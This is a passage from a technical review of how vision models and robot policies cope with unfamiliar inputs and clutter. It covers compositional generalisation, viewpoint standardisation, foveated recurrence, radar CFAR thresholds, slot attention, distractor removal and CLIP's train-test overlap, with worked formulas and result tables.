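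Madan and colleagues then compared a shared network, which computes one set of features for both questions, with two networks that share no layers. The shared network was equal or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks were far better on unseen ones with all five types of convolutional network. Separate networks have more units, so the team doubled the width of the shared network as a control, but this hardly helped. Networks that split partway through fell in between, and did worse the more layers they shared.

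To explain this, the researchers measured how specialised each unit in the last convolutional layer was. Let â be a unit's average activity for the category it responds to most, and ā its average for the others. Its selectivity S, its invariance to viewpoint I and its specialisation Γ are

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā),  I = 1 − (max − min),  Γ = √(S · I)

where max and min are the unit's highest and lowest average activity for its preferred category across viewpoints. A unit with â = 0.8 and ā = 0.2 has S = 0.6. If its activity for that category stays between 0.7 and 0.9 as the viewpoint changes, I = 0.8 and Γ = 0.69. Units that respond to viewpoint have an equivalent score.

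Units were more specialised in separate networks, and specialisation rose and fell with accuracy on unseen combinations. Madan and colleagues suggest that a separate network can discard information irrelevant to its own task, while a shared one must keep the information for both tasks. This is plausible, but they did not change the units' specialisation directly, so specialisation may accompany good generalisation without causing it.

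The Biased-Cars scenes contain trees, street furniture and pedestrians, and some of the cars are partly hidden. But the reported accuracies combine clear and cluttered scenes, so they do not isolate the effect of clutter. The researchers left images with several objects for later work.

These older networks learned from scratch. Later work still shows a benefit from more combinations. For example, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on coloured digits rose with the number of colours per digit. Keeping factors separate has helped less reliably.

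### Inverting a model of how images arise

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) gave networks a separate vector, or slot, for each object and background in a picture. The networks still failed on new combinations. The researchers argue that such networks work in the wrong direction.

An encoder turns an image into a description of the scene, and a decoder turns a description into an image. The researchers assume that each slot zₖ contributes its own part of the image, with limited interaction between slots. In the simplest version, the image is a sum:

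f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

A designer can build a decoder that gives each slot its own network and adds the outputs to form the image. The slots' contributions to each pixel then add up, as features do in the linearly factored representations that Uselis and colleagues studied. Because the addition is built into the decoder, it also holds for combinations that never occurred in training.

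The opposite direction has no such simple form, as an invented image with two pixels shows. Let x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂³. Each factor contributes a term of its own to each pixel. To recover the factors, let h(u) be the number that gives u when added to its own cube. Then

z₂ = h(x₁ − x₂) and z₁ = x₁ − h(x₁ − x₂)

so both answers depend on both pixels together. With as many pixels as factors, there is still an exact rule that an encoder must obey. Real images have far more pixels than factors, and the possible images form a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel values. The rule for the encoder then applies only along this surface, and its shape is unknown where training has no images. Brady and colleagues prove that away from the surface the encoder's first and second derivatives can be almost anything.

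A system can instead learn a decoder and perceive by inverting it, using search or replay. In search, the encoder makes an initial estimate of the slots z, and the system adjusts them step by step to reduce ‖x − f(z)‖², the squared difference between the real image x and the decoder's version f(z). In replay, which resembles data augmentation, the system recombines slots from training images, decodes them into new images, and trains the encoder on those.

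To test this, the researchers used computer-generated pictures that each showed two animals, from a set of 32 kinds, on one of ten backgrounds. An answer counted as correct only if both animals and the background were right. The table gives accuracy in per cent for encoders trained from scratch, without search or replay. All of these encoders scored at least 99.8 per cent on familiar combinations.

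| Unseen combination | Share of images used in training | Two supervised encoders | Encoder trained with a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 26 | below 0.01 (both) | 7.9 |
| Animal and texture | 63 | 53.2 and 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Animal and animal | 50 | 98.0 and 95.9 | 99.9 |

On new backgrounds, the supervised encoders did no better than guessing. Replay raised the accuracy of the model with a decoder from 7.9 to 83.4 per cent, and search improved it further. Shuffling was impossible for new textures because an animal and its texture share a slot, but search still helped.

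The results support using a decoder more strongly than they support the particular rule built into it. A decoder without that rule reached 78.5 per cent after replay, nearly as much as the decoder with it. A decoder without slots gained much less from search than the slot-based decoder did. The search favoured slots that the classifier could label with confidence, as well as slots that matched the image.

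Search is slow. Each step took about 215 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images, and the researchers put the number of steps at 750 per batch, which comes to 161 seconds, or 5 seconds per image. Replay takes its extra time during training instead, where 15,000 steps of 170 milliseconds take about 43 minutes.

Brady and colleagues did not test crowded scenes. The two animals in each of their images never covered each other, which may be why ordinary encoders handled new pairs so well. Their theory requires that each image match only one possible scene. They acknowledge that strong occlusion can violate this requirement, as when a box hides the handle that distinguishes a mug from a tin.

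### Scene geometry and frames of reference

When the camera changes, a system can rely on known geometry, because the objects stay where they are in space and only their projection onto the image changes. *ARGUS* (Sathua, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) uses this to give a robot policy every scene from the same viewpoint, wherever the real cameras are.

The method starts with images from two cameras whose positions are known. VGGT, a large pretrained model of 3D scenes, estimates a cloud of coloured points from these images, but in arbitrary units. To convert the units to metres, the software compares the estimated distance between the cameras with the true distance. If VGGT places the cameras 0.4 units apart and they are really 1.2 m apart, the software multiplies every coordinate by three. It then converts the points to the robot's coordinates and renders them from a fixed virtual camera.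 The policy receives only this rendered image.

The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of four real tasks with two fixed cameras, then tested the policies with cameras in five regions around the table, spanning roughly 135°. One of these regions was where the cameras had been during training. The results table pools the four tasks.

| Method | Success near the training cameras (per cent of 40 trials) | Success in the other four regions (per cent of 160 trials) |
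|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 57.5 | 3.1 |
| VISTA | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| ARGUS | 87.5 | 68.1 |

VISTA, which trains on artificially generated views, did badly on every task except unfolding a towel. ARGUS was better than the ordinary policy even near the training cameras, so not all of its advantage comes from handling new views. But it lost only 19 points when the cameras moved, while the ordinary policy lost 54. ARGUS had an overall success rate of 72 per cent when trained with fixed cameras in two positions per task, and 66.5 per cent when trained with cameras in 200 positions. Varying the cameras in training apparently added little once the software had standardised the view.

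ARGUS still needs training coverage, because VGGT must interpret the new view correctly. Small errors in VGGT's estimates made the rendered picture shift from moment to moment, which spoiled precise tasks such as grasping a button. Each prediction also took about half a second longer. Sathua and colleagues kept the scene the same in training and testing, so they did not test new clutter. But they found that surfaces hidden from both cameras left holes in the rendered picture, which sometimes obscured small objects, and a crowded table would have more hidden surfaces.

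The policy's output needs a suitable frame of reference too. Suppose the robot's arm should move 5 cm away from its base. Moving the camera doesn't change this movement in the base's coordinates, but in the camera's coordinates it might be 5 cm to the left from one position and 5 cm straight ahead from another. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) therefore treats the movement as invariant to the camera only if the policy expresses it in the base's coordinates and both views show what the task requires.

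The second condition matters in practice. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a policy trained on pairs of simultaneous views that call for the same movement. With new cameras, it did better than an ordinary policy but still failed in 16 of 30 attempts to take headphones off a stand. Most failures occurred close to contact, where the new views hid the thin headband.

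Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, let the frame vary with the situation. Pulling a drawer open by 1 cm is the movement (1, 0, 0) in fixed coordinates if the drawer faces east, and (0, 1, 0) if it faces north. In a frame aligned with the drawer, it is (1, 0, 0) both times. At each step their policy, MCF-Proto, predicts a rotation R from the images and instruction, composes a movement in the rotated frame from a few learned patterns, and converts it back with

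Δx = R · Δx_local

On LIBERO-Plus, MCF-Proto succeeded in 69.7 per cent of trials with a changed camera and 66.0 per cent with a changed starting position. Yang and colleagues list OpenVLA-OFT at 59.7 and 37.2 per cent, a few points above the zero-shot scores that Fei and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to the local frame. But MCF-Proto gained more under changed lighting (12.5 points), which does not alter the geometry, than with a changed camera (10.0 points). They did not measure how much the frame contributes with a changed camera, because they compared versions with and without each component only on the standard tasks. On those tasks, the frame alone raised success from 93.8 to 94.7 per cent, and the frame and patterns together raised it to 96.9.

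The network also has to predict R from the image, so an unfamiliar view can produce a wrong frame and therefore a wrong movement. MCF-Proto scored 82.1 per cent on the layout axis, 5 points above OpenVLA-OFT, but this axis mixes clutter from added objects with moved targets.

### Looking in small steps

Some inputs are unfamiliar because they are larger than anything in training. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (July 2026), Madan, Haresh and colleagues (a different Madan) trained networks on pictures of 2 to 10 switches and tested them on up to 20. In one task, the network had to say whether the number of pressed switches was odd or even. In another, it had to follow arrows from switch to switch, counting in steps of one through 0, 1 and 2 and reversing the direction of the count at each pressed switch.

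The number of on-off patterns grows from 1,024 with 10 switches to more than a million with 20. A network that processes the whole picture at once may learn a shortcut that works only for the familiar sizes. A network that processes one switch at a time needs to store only whether the count so far is odd or even. Two possible stored values and two kinds of switch make four cases, all of which occur in training. The counting task has twelve cases. If the network uses the same rule at every step, a longer picture requires more repetitions of familiar steps.

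The researchers' model, FoveAgent-LSTM, receives a small sharp view and a wider blurred one at each step. It updates an internal state, then chooses where to look next or gives its answer. It learned from 50,000 example sequences per task, generated by a program that knew where the switches were. On both tasks, its accuracy stayed high with 11 to 20 switches and at image resolutions it was not trained on. Qwen2.5-VL, which the researchers trained on the same tasks using the whole image, did well on familiar sizes but declined sharply on larger ones.

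Two further experiments tested local views and recurrence separately. The recurrent network no longer generalised to more switches when the researchers gave it the full sharp image, either alone or with the small views. When they fed the same sequence of small views to different networks, only those that strictly updated a state from one step to the next generalised. Transformers, which can compare all the views at once, did not. Madan, Haresh and colleagues conclude that local views and recurrence are both necessary, but their experiments show this only for the designs and simple tasks they tried. The method also needs examples of where to look, which are easy to generate for switches but not for scenes such as kitchens.

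The ranking reversed when the researchers tested clutter. They used a conjunction search like that of Campbell and colleagues, with fewer than 10 distractors in training and more in the test. Qwen2.5-VL, which receives the whole image, clearly outperformed FoveAgent-LSTM. Searching for one object requires no running count, so a network can compare all the locations at once. The comparison is not entirely even, because Qwen2.5-VL is much larger and had already learned from many other images. The researchers also enlarged the picture as they added distractors, so the objects did not become more crowded.

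On graphs with competing curves, however, close-ups helped. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL sharp close-ups as well as the whole image and asked where a named curve crosses zero. Training images had up to six graphs, and their curves had up to six crossings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | Whole image, sharp | Whole image at half resolution, with close-ups | Whole image, sharp, with close-ups |
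|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar numbers | 57.2 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| More graphs | 50.1 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| More crossings | 32.6 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| More of both | 35.5 | 59.7 | 57.5 |

When the graph in question contained at least two curves, accuracy on familiar numbers of crossings was 26.6 per cent with the whole image alone and 65.2 per cent with the half-resolution image and close-ups. With more crossings, accuracy was 1.1 and 62.4 per cent respectively. Close-ups may have helped here mainly by making fine detail legible, since this model was not recurrent and a sharp view of the whole image did it little harm.

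## Which architectures help with clutter?

A system can limit the harm from clutter by selecting the relevant part of its input before or while it interprets the scene. The close-ups that helped Qwen2.5-VL read tangled curves did this. Selection can lower the excess risk by leaving the network a simpler function to learn, but it cannot recover a handle hidden behind a box. It is also hard to find the relevant part before recognising it.

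### Estimating the local background

In radar, clutter means unwanted echoes, such as those from rain, the ground or the sea. A radar divides distance into short cells and measures the power of the echo from each. Rohling (1983) explains in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* that a fixed threshold would be enough if every target stood in front of an empty background. But with a threshold low enough to detect a distant aircraft in clear air, the radar may also report a rain shower as a target.

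Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detectors therefore set a separate threshold for each cell. The cell-averaging version takes the mean power Z of N neighbouring cells and reports a target if the tested cell's power exceeds αZ. The average usually leaves out the cells right next to the tested one, because a target's own energy can spill into them.

The multiplier α depends on the false-alarm rate P that the engineer will accept. Suppose the background power in each cell is independent and exponentially distributed with mean μ. A cell without a target then exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/μ). Putting αZ in place of t and averaging over the N neighbours gives

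P = E[e^(−αZ/μ)] = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

Solving for α gives the formula that *A Point Cloud Enhancement Method for 4D mmWave Radar Imagery* (2024) uses:

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

The false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the mean μ, so it is the same in drizzle and in a downpour. With N = 16 cells and a false-alarm probability of P = 0.0001, P^(−1/16) is 1.778 and the threshold multiplier α is about 12.5. If μ were known exactly, a threshold of 9.2μ would give the same false-alarm rate. The higher multiplier allows for the error in estimating μ from only 16 cells.

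The formula holds only if the tested cell and its neighbours share the same background, which they don't at the edge of a shower. Suppose the tested cell lies just inside the rain, with eight neighbours also in the rain and eight in air that returns almost no power. Only the eight rainy cells contribute to the mean, so it is about half what it should be, and the false-alarm rate is 1.778^(−8) = 0.01, a hundred times the intended rate. Just outside the shower, the threshold is too high. If rain returns 100 times as much power as clear air, the mean is (8 · 1 + 8 · 100)/16 = 50.5 times the clear-air level, and a target has to be about 50 times stronger than usual to be detected.

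Greatest-of CFAR corrects the threshold inside the shower by averaging the neighbours on each side separately and multiplying the larger mean by a constant. Rohling gives this constant as 19.36 for 16 neighbours and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. But the method also counts a second target as background. If two targets of equal power A are close together, each adds A/8 to one of the other's eight-neighbour means. This raises the threshold to at least 2.4A, so the radar misses both targets, however strong they are.

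Rohling proposed sorting the neighbours by power and using the k-th smallest as the estimate. In simulations with N = 24 and k = 17, a second target hardly changed the threshold, because it affected only the top of the list. If half the neighbours lie in rain, the 17th value comes from the rain. *A Low-Complexity Radar Detector Outperforming OS-CFAR for Indoor Drone Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) reports that this version has been widely adopted in car radars.

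A neural network can learn the decision rule instead, but its performance depends on what the training data cover. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a network trained on a baseline dataset did worse than cell averaging. It did clearly better once the training set also included signals of reduced bandwidth and recordings without targets. Even then it generalised poorly to weak, distorted echoes, whereas the cell-averaging threshold adapted to the lower power. Some designs combine the two approaches. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, describes one that turns CFAR decisions into a map of where to attend and feeds the map to a convolutional network.

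### Attention and foveation

A transformer computes its own attention weights from the image. It divides the image into patches and calculates two vectors for each patch i, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the keys with a query vector q, which might encode the word "mug". Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on patch i is

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

and the output is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. Suppose the mug fills one patch with a score q · k of 3, and every other patch scores 0. The mug gets 80 per cent of the weight if there are five other patches, but only 29 per cent if there are fifty. If a bowl also scores 3, it gets as much weight as the mug. Attention therefore reduces the influence of distractors only if their keys match the query less well than the target's key does.

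*Anchors That Move Without Collapsing* (Gupta, 2026) examines where attention goes when no query describes the target. The test, Cluttered CIFAR-10, places a photograph of an object at random on a black canvas, covering 6.25 per cent of its area, and adds eight fragments of other photographs as distractors. The network has to name the object in the complete photograph.

Gupta's transformer passes information between distant patches through 16 anchors, vectors that each summarise one region of the canvas. In one version, all the anchors stay on a regular grid. In the other, four stay on a grid and twelve move to the peaks of an importance map that the network learns from the classification task. Each patch belongs only to its nearest anchor, so anchors that are close together summarise smaller regions. The table gives accuracy after 30 passes through the training data.

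| Network | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Transformer with attention among all patches | 62.0 |
| The same, with added attention within small windows | 65.1 |
| Transformer with fixed anchors | 65.3 |
| Transformer with moving anchors | 66.8 |
| PVTv2-B0, a transformer that works at several scales | 75.1 |
| ResNet-18, an ordinary convolutional network | 86.1 |

Letting the anchors move raised the score by 1.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 2.6). ResNet-18, which has no such mechanism, scored a further 19 points higher. All the networks learned from scratch on a fairly small dataset, and Gupta concludes that the assumptions built into convolution mattered more than how a plain transformer routes information. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how quickly each network learned to recognise objects at all, rather than how well it coped with distractors.

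The moving anchors gathered on the distractors as well as the object, while a few large regions covered the empty background. The importance map had learned to distinguish content from background, but not the object from the distractors. This is unsurprising, because the distractors were pieces of real photographs and the network had no advance information about which object to look for. Gupta suggests that making the map depend on a question might move the anchors to the right object, but did not test this.

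How a network combines its patches at the end is also a form of selection. Gupta trained networks to list the types of traffic sign in street scenes 1,920 pixels wide, where a sign may cover less than 1 per cent of the image. When the networks averaged their features over the whole scene, they scored between 8 and 12 on a scale where guessing scores 3.1 and a perfect result scores 100. A pretrained ResNet-18 scored 8.7 with averaging and 47.8 when it kept the largest value of each feature. If a sign fills one patch in a hundred, averaging reduces its contribution to a hundredth, while taking the maximum can preserve it in full. But the maximum mixes features from different objects, as in the example of the 0 and the 1, so it suits a few signs in a wide scene better than a crowd of similar objects.

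A foveated system, like the human eye, records a sharp image only around the point where it looks, so distractors far from that point contribute little detail. It still has to decide where to look, which Volokitin and colleagues' multi-scale network could not do. A blurred overview can show where a large object is but may lose a small one. When Gupta shrank the street scenes to 480 pixels wide, the typical sign shrank from 134 pixels to about 34, and a transformer scored 15.8, compared with 28.6 to 30.3 for transformers at full resolution.

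### Dividing the scene into objects

Instead of looking for one target, a network can divide the whole scene among slots, ideally one for each object. Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a fixed number of slots. Each slot k has a query qₖ, and the network divides each patch i among the slots with the weights

aᵢₖ = exp(qₖ · kᵢ) / Σₗ exp(qₗ · kᵢ)

In ordinary attention, the weights for one query sum to 1 over all the patches. In slot attention, the weights for one patch sum to 1 over all the slots, so the more of a patch one slot gets, the less is left for the others. If a patch of the mug scores 2 for one of two slots and 0 for the other, the slots get 88 and 12 per cent of it. Each slot then updates its query using a weighted average of its patches, and the network repeats the process a few times. It learns without labels, by reconstructing the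 image from the slots. Slots can also prevent binding errors, because each slot keeps its own object's features together.

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested slot attention and three other object-based models on five sets of computer-generated scenes. They measured how well each model separated the objects, and trained a small network to predict each object's properties, such as colour and size, from its slot.

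When one object had an unfamiliar colour or shape, the models usually still separated the objects well. An unfamiliar texture, copied from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, sometimes made separation moderately worse. Predictions about the unchanged objects stayed about as accurate, but those about the changed object were often much worse. Slots thus confined the effect of a coverage gap to the object that caused it. In the circle-drawing models that Sethi and colleagues tested, by contrast, an unfamiliar position also distorted the circle's size.

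Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square, or adding more objects than in training, made separation only slightly worse. Cropping the image and enlarging the rest often made it much worse. Predictions of object properties generally became less accurate under all these changes. Dittadi and colleagues then retrained the small prediction network on the altered scenes while keeping the slots as they were. Accuracy recovered only a little, so the slots themselves had become less informative.

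The tolerance of extra objects is encouraging for crowded tables, but these scenes were much simpler than a kitchen, and each object's properties were independent of the others'. Brady and colleagues later showed that networks with slots can still fail on new combinations of animal and background. Gupta tested competition between slots as one component of a transformer that classifies ordinary photographs. Without competition, the network's 16 summaries drew on almost the same patches, with an average similarity of 0.998. Competition reduced this only to 0.79. Giving each summary its own fixed region reduced it to zero and raised accuracy from 42.1 to 46.3 per cent.

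### Removing distractors before a robot acts

Slots divide a scene without identifying the object that a robot should pick up. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) used an instruction to choose the object. One network outlines every object in the view from a fixed camera, and the software writes a number on each. A vision-language model reads an instruction such as "place ketchup in the bin" and picks the numbers of the ketchup and the bin. It then finds the same objects in the view from a second camera on the robot's wrist. The software blanks out everything else and replaces the remaining colours with estimated depth. A robot policy, π0 or its variant π0-FAST, receives only these images, the instruction and the position of the arm.

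The researchers fine-tuned two policies with distractor removal and four ordinary policies that received the full camera images. All six were trained on 2,000 demonstrations with eight grocery objects, each shown alone beside the bin. With no distractors, every policy succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials. With seven distractors, the ordinary policies succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent, while the two with distractor removal stayed near 80 per cent.

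This comparison exaggerates how hard clutter is for ordinary policies. Each demonstration showed only one object to pick up, so a policy could imitate them all without using the object's name. The ordinary policies seem to have learned to ignore the name. When the instruction named an object that was not there, they often picked up whatever was on the table, in many cases more than 75 per cent of the time. With seven distractors, they did no better than a robot that picks one of the eight objects at random, which would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on cluttered scenes might therefore have closed part of the gap, as it did for Rasouli and colleagues.

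Further tests with π0 separated the effects of removing distractors and replacing colour with depth. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Images given to π0 | Familiar objects with distractors | Unfamiliar objects with four distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Full camera images | 5 | 11 |
| Distractors removed, colours kept | 83 | 70 |
| Distractors removed, depth instead of colour | 85 | 78 |

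Most of the gain comes from removing distractors. Depth added 2 points with familiar objects but 8 with unfamiliar ones, perhaps because a new bottle differs from a familiar one more in colour than in shape. The unfamiliar objects may not all have been new, since the lists of familiar and unfamiliar objects both include a "green coffee bag".

The method fails when the outlining network merges objects that stand close together or hide each other, because the policy then receives the target and its neighbour as one shape. Blanking out the distractors also removes the information the arm needs to avoid them, and Vo and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance for later work. Even after optimisation, the extra processing lengthened an average run with π0 from 26.5 to 29.8 seconds.

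Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, removed distractors without retraining the policy. For the instruction "put spoon on towel", their method searches the image for spoons and towels, and separately for a list of possible distractors such as forks and spatulas. The segmentation model may label a spatula as a spoon, so the method compares its confidence in the two labels. Let σ be its confidence that an object is a spoon, and g the amount by which σ exceeds its confidence in the best competing label. The method keeps the object with the highest value of

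(1 + g) · σ

In an example from the paper, a spatula gets 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, so g = −0.3 and its score is 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42. A spoon with 0.8 as a spoon and 0.3 as a spatula would score 1.5 · 0.8 = 1.2. The method then erases the listed distractors and fills the holes with artificial background. It does this once, on the first camera image, and reuses the result for the rest of the run.

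Tests of the method in the SIMPLER simulator used 0 to 18 distractors, with 200 trials for each condition. With 18 distractors that looked like a spoon or had a similar use, π0 put the spoon on the towel in 43.0 per cent of trials on its own and 77.5 per cent with the method. Success fell to 65.0 per cent without the label comparison, because the method then sometimes erased the real spoon.

It fell further, to 56.5 per cent, when they filled the holes with a flat average colour. Roder and Schweighofer lost only about two points by filling holes this way, but their network had trained on such images. π0 had not, so the flat patches were themselves outside its training coverage. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem by training their policies on images with the background already blanked out.

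### When removal does harm

When the task was putting a carrot on a plate, removing distractors consistently lowered success. Without this removal, the policies did slightly better with a moderate number of distractors than with none, and got worse only as the table became more crowded. Song and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned from scenes with many objects, which served as visual reference points, and that the artificial background sometimes distorted the scene.

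The distractors were at random places on the table, so they could have given little direct evidence of where the carrot was. If they helped, it was more likely because a table with several objects resembled the training scenes more than a bare one did. Removing them would then have reduced clutter but moved the image outside the training coverage. Training the policy on some bare tables would test this explanation. If it is right, a few distractors should no longer help.

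In other scenes, the surroundings help identify the object, as the road does for a distant car or the sink for a half-hidden tap above it. Isolating the object discards that evidence and can raise the Bayes risk, even if it makes the remaining image easier for the network to interpret.

Mistakes in choosing which objects to remove can also make a policy fail. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability u on a crowded table and c on a clear one, and the method removes the right objects with probability r. If every wrong removal causes a failure, removal helps only when rc > u. Song and colleagues asked π0 for the "spoon with green handle" among objects with similar features. With their method and no distractors, it succeeded in 87 per cent of trials. Without the method, it succeeded in 74 per cent with one distractor and 57 per cent with four. For removal to help, it would therefore have to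 be right more than 85 per cent of the time with one distractor, but only more than 66 per cent of the time with four. The method lowered success to 69 per cent with one distractor and raised it to 73 per cent with four, so a robot might do best to remove objects only when the table is crowded.

A gentler option is to weaken the irrelevant parts of an image without deleting them. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, give each patch a relevance α between 0 and 1, computed from the patch, its surroundings and the instruction. Words that match a few patches strongly count for more than words that match the whole image equally. The policy multiplies each patch's vector by α at the start. In later layers, it also multiplies any vector with α below 0.3 by

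1 − 0.5(1 − α)

which is 0.55 for a patch with α = 0.1. Each layer thus keeps at least half of the vector, though the reductions can build up over many layers. Unlike attention weights that must sum to 1, one patch's relevance does not automatically fall when another's rises, so all the patches of a large object can score highly. A penalty in training keeps the average near 0.4, to stop the policy from marking everything as relevant.

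This raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6 to 72.6 per cent. The gain is small, and scores rose on all seven axes, including instruction wording, so it does not show a specific benefit against clutter. Feng and colleagues also tested their policy on a real robot, adding unfamiliar distractors or changing the tabletop. It completed more trials than the original in every task and condition, with 25 trials each.

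Any learned selector also has limited coverage. Vo and colleagues trained their outlining network on their own groceries and a public set of tabletop items such as bottles, cans and cups. Most of their unfamiliar test objects were more bottles and bags. Song and colleagues' method removes only the kinds of distractor on its list, so an unlisted object stays in the image. If a selector fails to recognise an oddly shaped mug as an object, blanking out everything it didn't select erases the mug, and a policy that could otherwise have picked it up can't.

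## Has large-scale pretraining removed either problem?

Many perception systems are now pretrained on a very large, general collection of images, often with captions, before engineers adapt them to a particular task with far fewer examples. A selector trained on hundreds of millions of web images would probably recognise more oddly shaped mugs than one trained on groceries and tabletop items. Web images show objects in many styles, places and kinds of light, and they include many crowded kitchens, so pretraining could in principle help with both coverage and clutter.

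### Two explanations for good scores

For years, researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, and tested them on collections made to differ from it. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to ordinary photographs. Networks trained only on ImageNet often did badly on these tests. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, did much better on several of them.

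One explanation is that training on varied data gave CLIP features that extend to new conditions. The other is that the web is full of drawings and blurred photographs, so the tests no longer lie outside the training coverage. Either would help a robot whose camera images resemble web photographs. But if the camera sits inside a gripper and views the mug through a strongly curved lens, only features that extend beyond the training coverage will help.

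Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP without the images most like the tests. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine of the angle between the vectors that an existing CLIP model computes for them. For each test image t, they removed every web image x that was more similar to t than any ImageNet photograph z was:

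s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z)

The study started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, after removing near-duplicates, and added the ImageNet training photographs. It filtered the images so that those left were no closer to the test images than ImageNet itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a separate training run for each test.

| Test | Web images removed | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
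|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

A network trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14 per cent on the sketches. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the most similar training images reduced it by only 5.4 points. There was little to remove for ObjectNet, because by this measure the web images were hardly closer to its unusual views than ImageNet was.

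CLIP's accuracy still depended on how similar the test images were to its training images. It classified 35 per cent of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69 per cent when the training data contained a near-copy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also selected the 100 million images most similar to six test sets, and CLIP did about as well when trained on these as when trained on 200 million.

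The experiment removed individual images, not whole styles. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed the most similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. CLIP may therefore have combined a familiar style with a familiar animal. That would be compositional generalisation, and it would fit the partly additive features that Uselis and colleagues found in large pretrained networks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether this happened. Their result rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but it does not show how well CLIP would handle a style absent from its training data.

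### Distortions made to be absent from the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, regard the older tests as compromised. They cite the 2023 experiment and a 2024 follow-up as evidence that tests of unusual styles overlap with LAION-400M, and they easily found web images resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They therefore invented six distortions that should be very rare on the web:

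- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping stars, circles and squares.
- Vertical Lines breaks it into bent vertical segments.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its colour channels.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Mosaic, Stickers and Geometric Shapes also add irrelevant content, so they test clutter as well as coverage.

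The task is to name the object in each picture from 16 categories. Each distortion is applied at five strengths. To check whether the distorted images still contained enough evidence to identify the object, Li and colleagues further trained a large network, pretrained on about two billion web images, on 336,000 images with the same distortions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Distortion | Before further training | After further training |
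|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

After pretraining on two billion general images, the network had an average error of 43 per cent across the six distortions. Retraining on a few hundred thousand relevant images reduced this to 12 per cent. The Bayes error can be no higher than the retrained network's error, so at least 30 of the original 43 percentage points were excess risk.

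Yet the pretrained networks did well compared with people. Nineteen people looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then chose a category. The best of the networks roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had done much better than networks on tests of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become better at handling unexpected images rather than merely having seen more of the test conditions.

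This is fairly good evidence that pretrained features extend to new conditions, though the comparison favours the machines. It uses the best of dozens of networks for each distortion, and the networks may have used the background as well as the object. It is also hard to prove that the distortions are novel. Networks score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, which is part of the evidence, but this could equally mean that the LAION-C images are harder. A separate measure of the distance between overall distributions of image features put LAION-C about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C about 40. The general-purpose models in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so newer ones may score higher.

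### Viewing direction in frozen networks

Engineers often freeze a pretrained network, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a small readout on its features. The kitchen robot's readout might learn from photographs taken at head height. How well it works from a crouch depends on whether the features keep changing with the viewpoint in the same way.

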